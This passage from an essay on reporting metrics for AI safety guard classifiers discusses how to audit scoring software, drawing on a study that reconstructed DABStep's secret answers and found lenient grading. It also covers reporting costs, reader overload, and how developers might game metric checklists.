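All nine cells use the same outputs, but the headline figure rises from 0.53 in the top left to 0.95 in the bottom right. Each figure is correct under its own convention. The highest is the least informative, because a classifier that cleared every conversation would already score a weighted F1 of 0.85.

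### How to audit a scorer

A complete report can still be wrong if the scoring software marks wrong answers as right. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) tested for this in another field, with AI agents that answer questions by querying a company's payments database. Ye used DABStep, a benchmark whose organisers keep the answers to its 450 test questions secret and grade submissions themselves.

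To score experiments without the official answers, Ye reconstructed them from the DABStep leaderboard, which publishes every submitted answer and whether the official grader accepted it. Ye collected 2,199 submissions and used an answer as the reference for a question if at least 75% of the accepted answers to that question agreed on it. This produced references for 401 questions. Ye recalculated 59 of them from the database, and all were right.

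Ye then submitted the answers of two methods for official grading. One method let the agent look up definitions as needed, and the other pasted the whole manual into its instructions. For the look-up method, Ye's grades matched the official ones on 382 of the 401 questions, or 95.3%. In all 19 disagreements, Ye's scorer had accepted an answer that the official grader rejected. If disagreements had been equally likely in either direction, the chance of all 19 going the same way would have been about 1 in 260,000.

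All 19 were among the 332 hard questions, where the lenient grades raised the method's accuracy by 5.7 points, from 52.4% to 58.1%. The other method gained 3.0 points, also entirely from wrong answers that Ye's scorer accepted.

Ye used the benchmark's own scoring code, but combining it with the reconstructed references made the scoring lenient in a way that auditing the code alone would not have revealed. The code rounds two numbers to the precision of the less exact one before comparing them. Some of the reconstructed answers had fewer decimal places than the official ones, so a wrong number could match after rounding.

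The look-up method gained more from the leniency, but it also won under official grading, scoring 51.9% against 18.8% on all 378 hard questions. Ye could not submit every experiment for official grading, so Ye estimated the effect of leniency on the rest from the share of accepted answers that did not exactly match the reference. The look-up method had 33 such answers, of which 19 were wrong. Applying the same error rate to the other method predicted a gain of 3.1 points, close to the measured 3.0. Across all the models tested, the look-up method led its rivals by 14 to 46 points, and correcting for leniency changed those leads by less than three points.

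A stricter scorer can also produce misleading results. In a 12-question pilot, Ye used a stricter scorer than the official one and found a statistically significant advantage for the look-up method that disappeared under the official rules.

The developer of a guard can audit its scoring similarly. A person grades a random sample of each guard's outputs without seeing the software's grades, and the developer separately counts the cases where the software was too lenient and those where it was too strict. The separate counts matter because 19 errors in one direction move a score much further than 10 in one direction and 9 in the other. Each guard needs its own audit because the software may read one guard's output format correctly but misread another's.

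Another easy test is to run the scoring software on outputs whose correct scores are known. A file with "unsafe" as the answer to every case should produce a recall of 1, a specificity of 0 and the F1 of a classifier that flags everything. A file of blank answers should produce a coverage of zero. If it gets a specificity of 100%, the software is counting missing verdicts as "safe". Some test answers should contain both "safe" and "unsafe", because a program that searches for "safe" will also find it inside "unsafe".

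### Cost, overload and gaming

Most of the ten items take almost no extra work to report, because the software already needs the counts to calculate F1. *RePolicy*'s evaluator, for example, keeps the counts for auditing, although the paper reports only F1. Precise confidence intervals take more work because they require more labeled cases. For a recall near 50%, 100 harmful cases give a margin of about ten points either way, and reducing it to three points takes more than 1,000. A developer who can't label that many cases can still publish the wide interval.

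Publishing the output for every case creates more serious problems. Some test material is private or illegal to share, although a developer can usually publish numbered verdicts without the texts. Verdicts can also reveal the reference labels. Ye could reconstruct most of DABStep's secret answers because the leaderboard publishes a grade for each answer. In a test with only two labels, a single submission graded case by case reveals every label, and a developer could then train a guard on them. For a secret test set, it is safer to publish the counts and the scoring code and let an independent auditor inspect the individual outputs.

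A long report may also overwhelm readers, who will probably remember one number whatever the developer publishes. Opitz gives an example from a 2017 tweet-classification contest with two joint winners. The first-listed winner's paper has 555 citations and the other winner's has 271. The paper on the fifth-placed system, which performed more evenly across the three classes, has 23. Citations are a crude measure, and the papers may differ in other ways. Opitz suggests naming several best systems when there is no strong case for any one metric.

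For a guard, the headline result should make sense when someone quotes it alone. "Caught 51 of 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 42 of 900 benign ones" fits on one line, and a journalist could not easily mistake it for an accuracy of 95%. The other results can go in a table for people choosing or installing the guard.

Developers can also game any fixed list. They can measure the false positive rate on easy inputs such as recipes and weather reports, or raise coverage by making the guard guess instead of abstaining. Checklists are also easy to ignore. The first version of STARD, from 2003, included an item on how researchers handled indeterminate results, but a decade later Shinkins and coauthors still found inconsistent reporting in their *BMJ* overview. A journal or a large customer could enforce the list by refusing incomplete reports, but it would also need to choose some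 of the test cases itself, because no list of metrics can stop a developer from picking easy ones.
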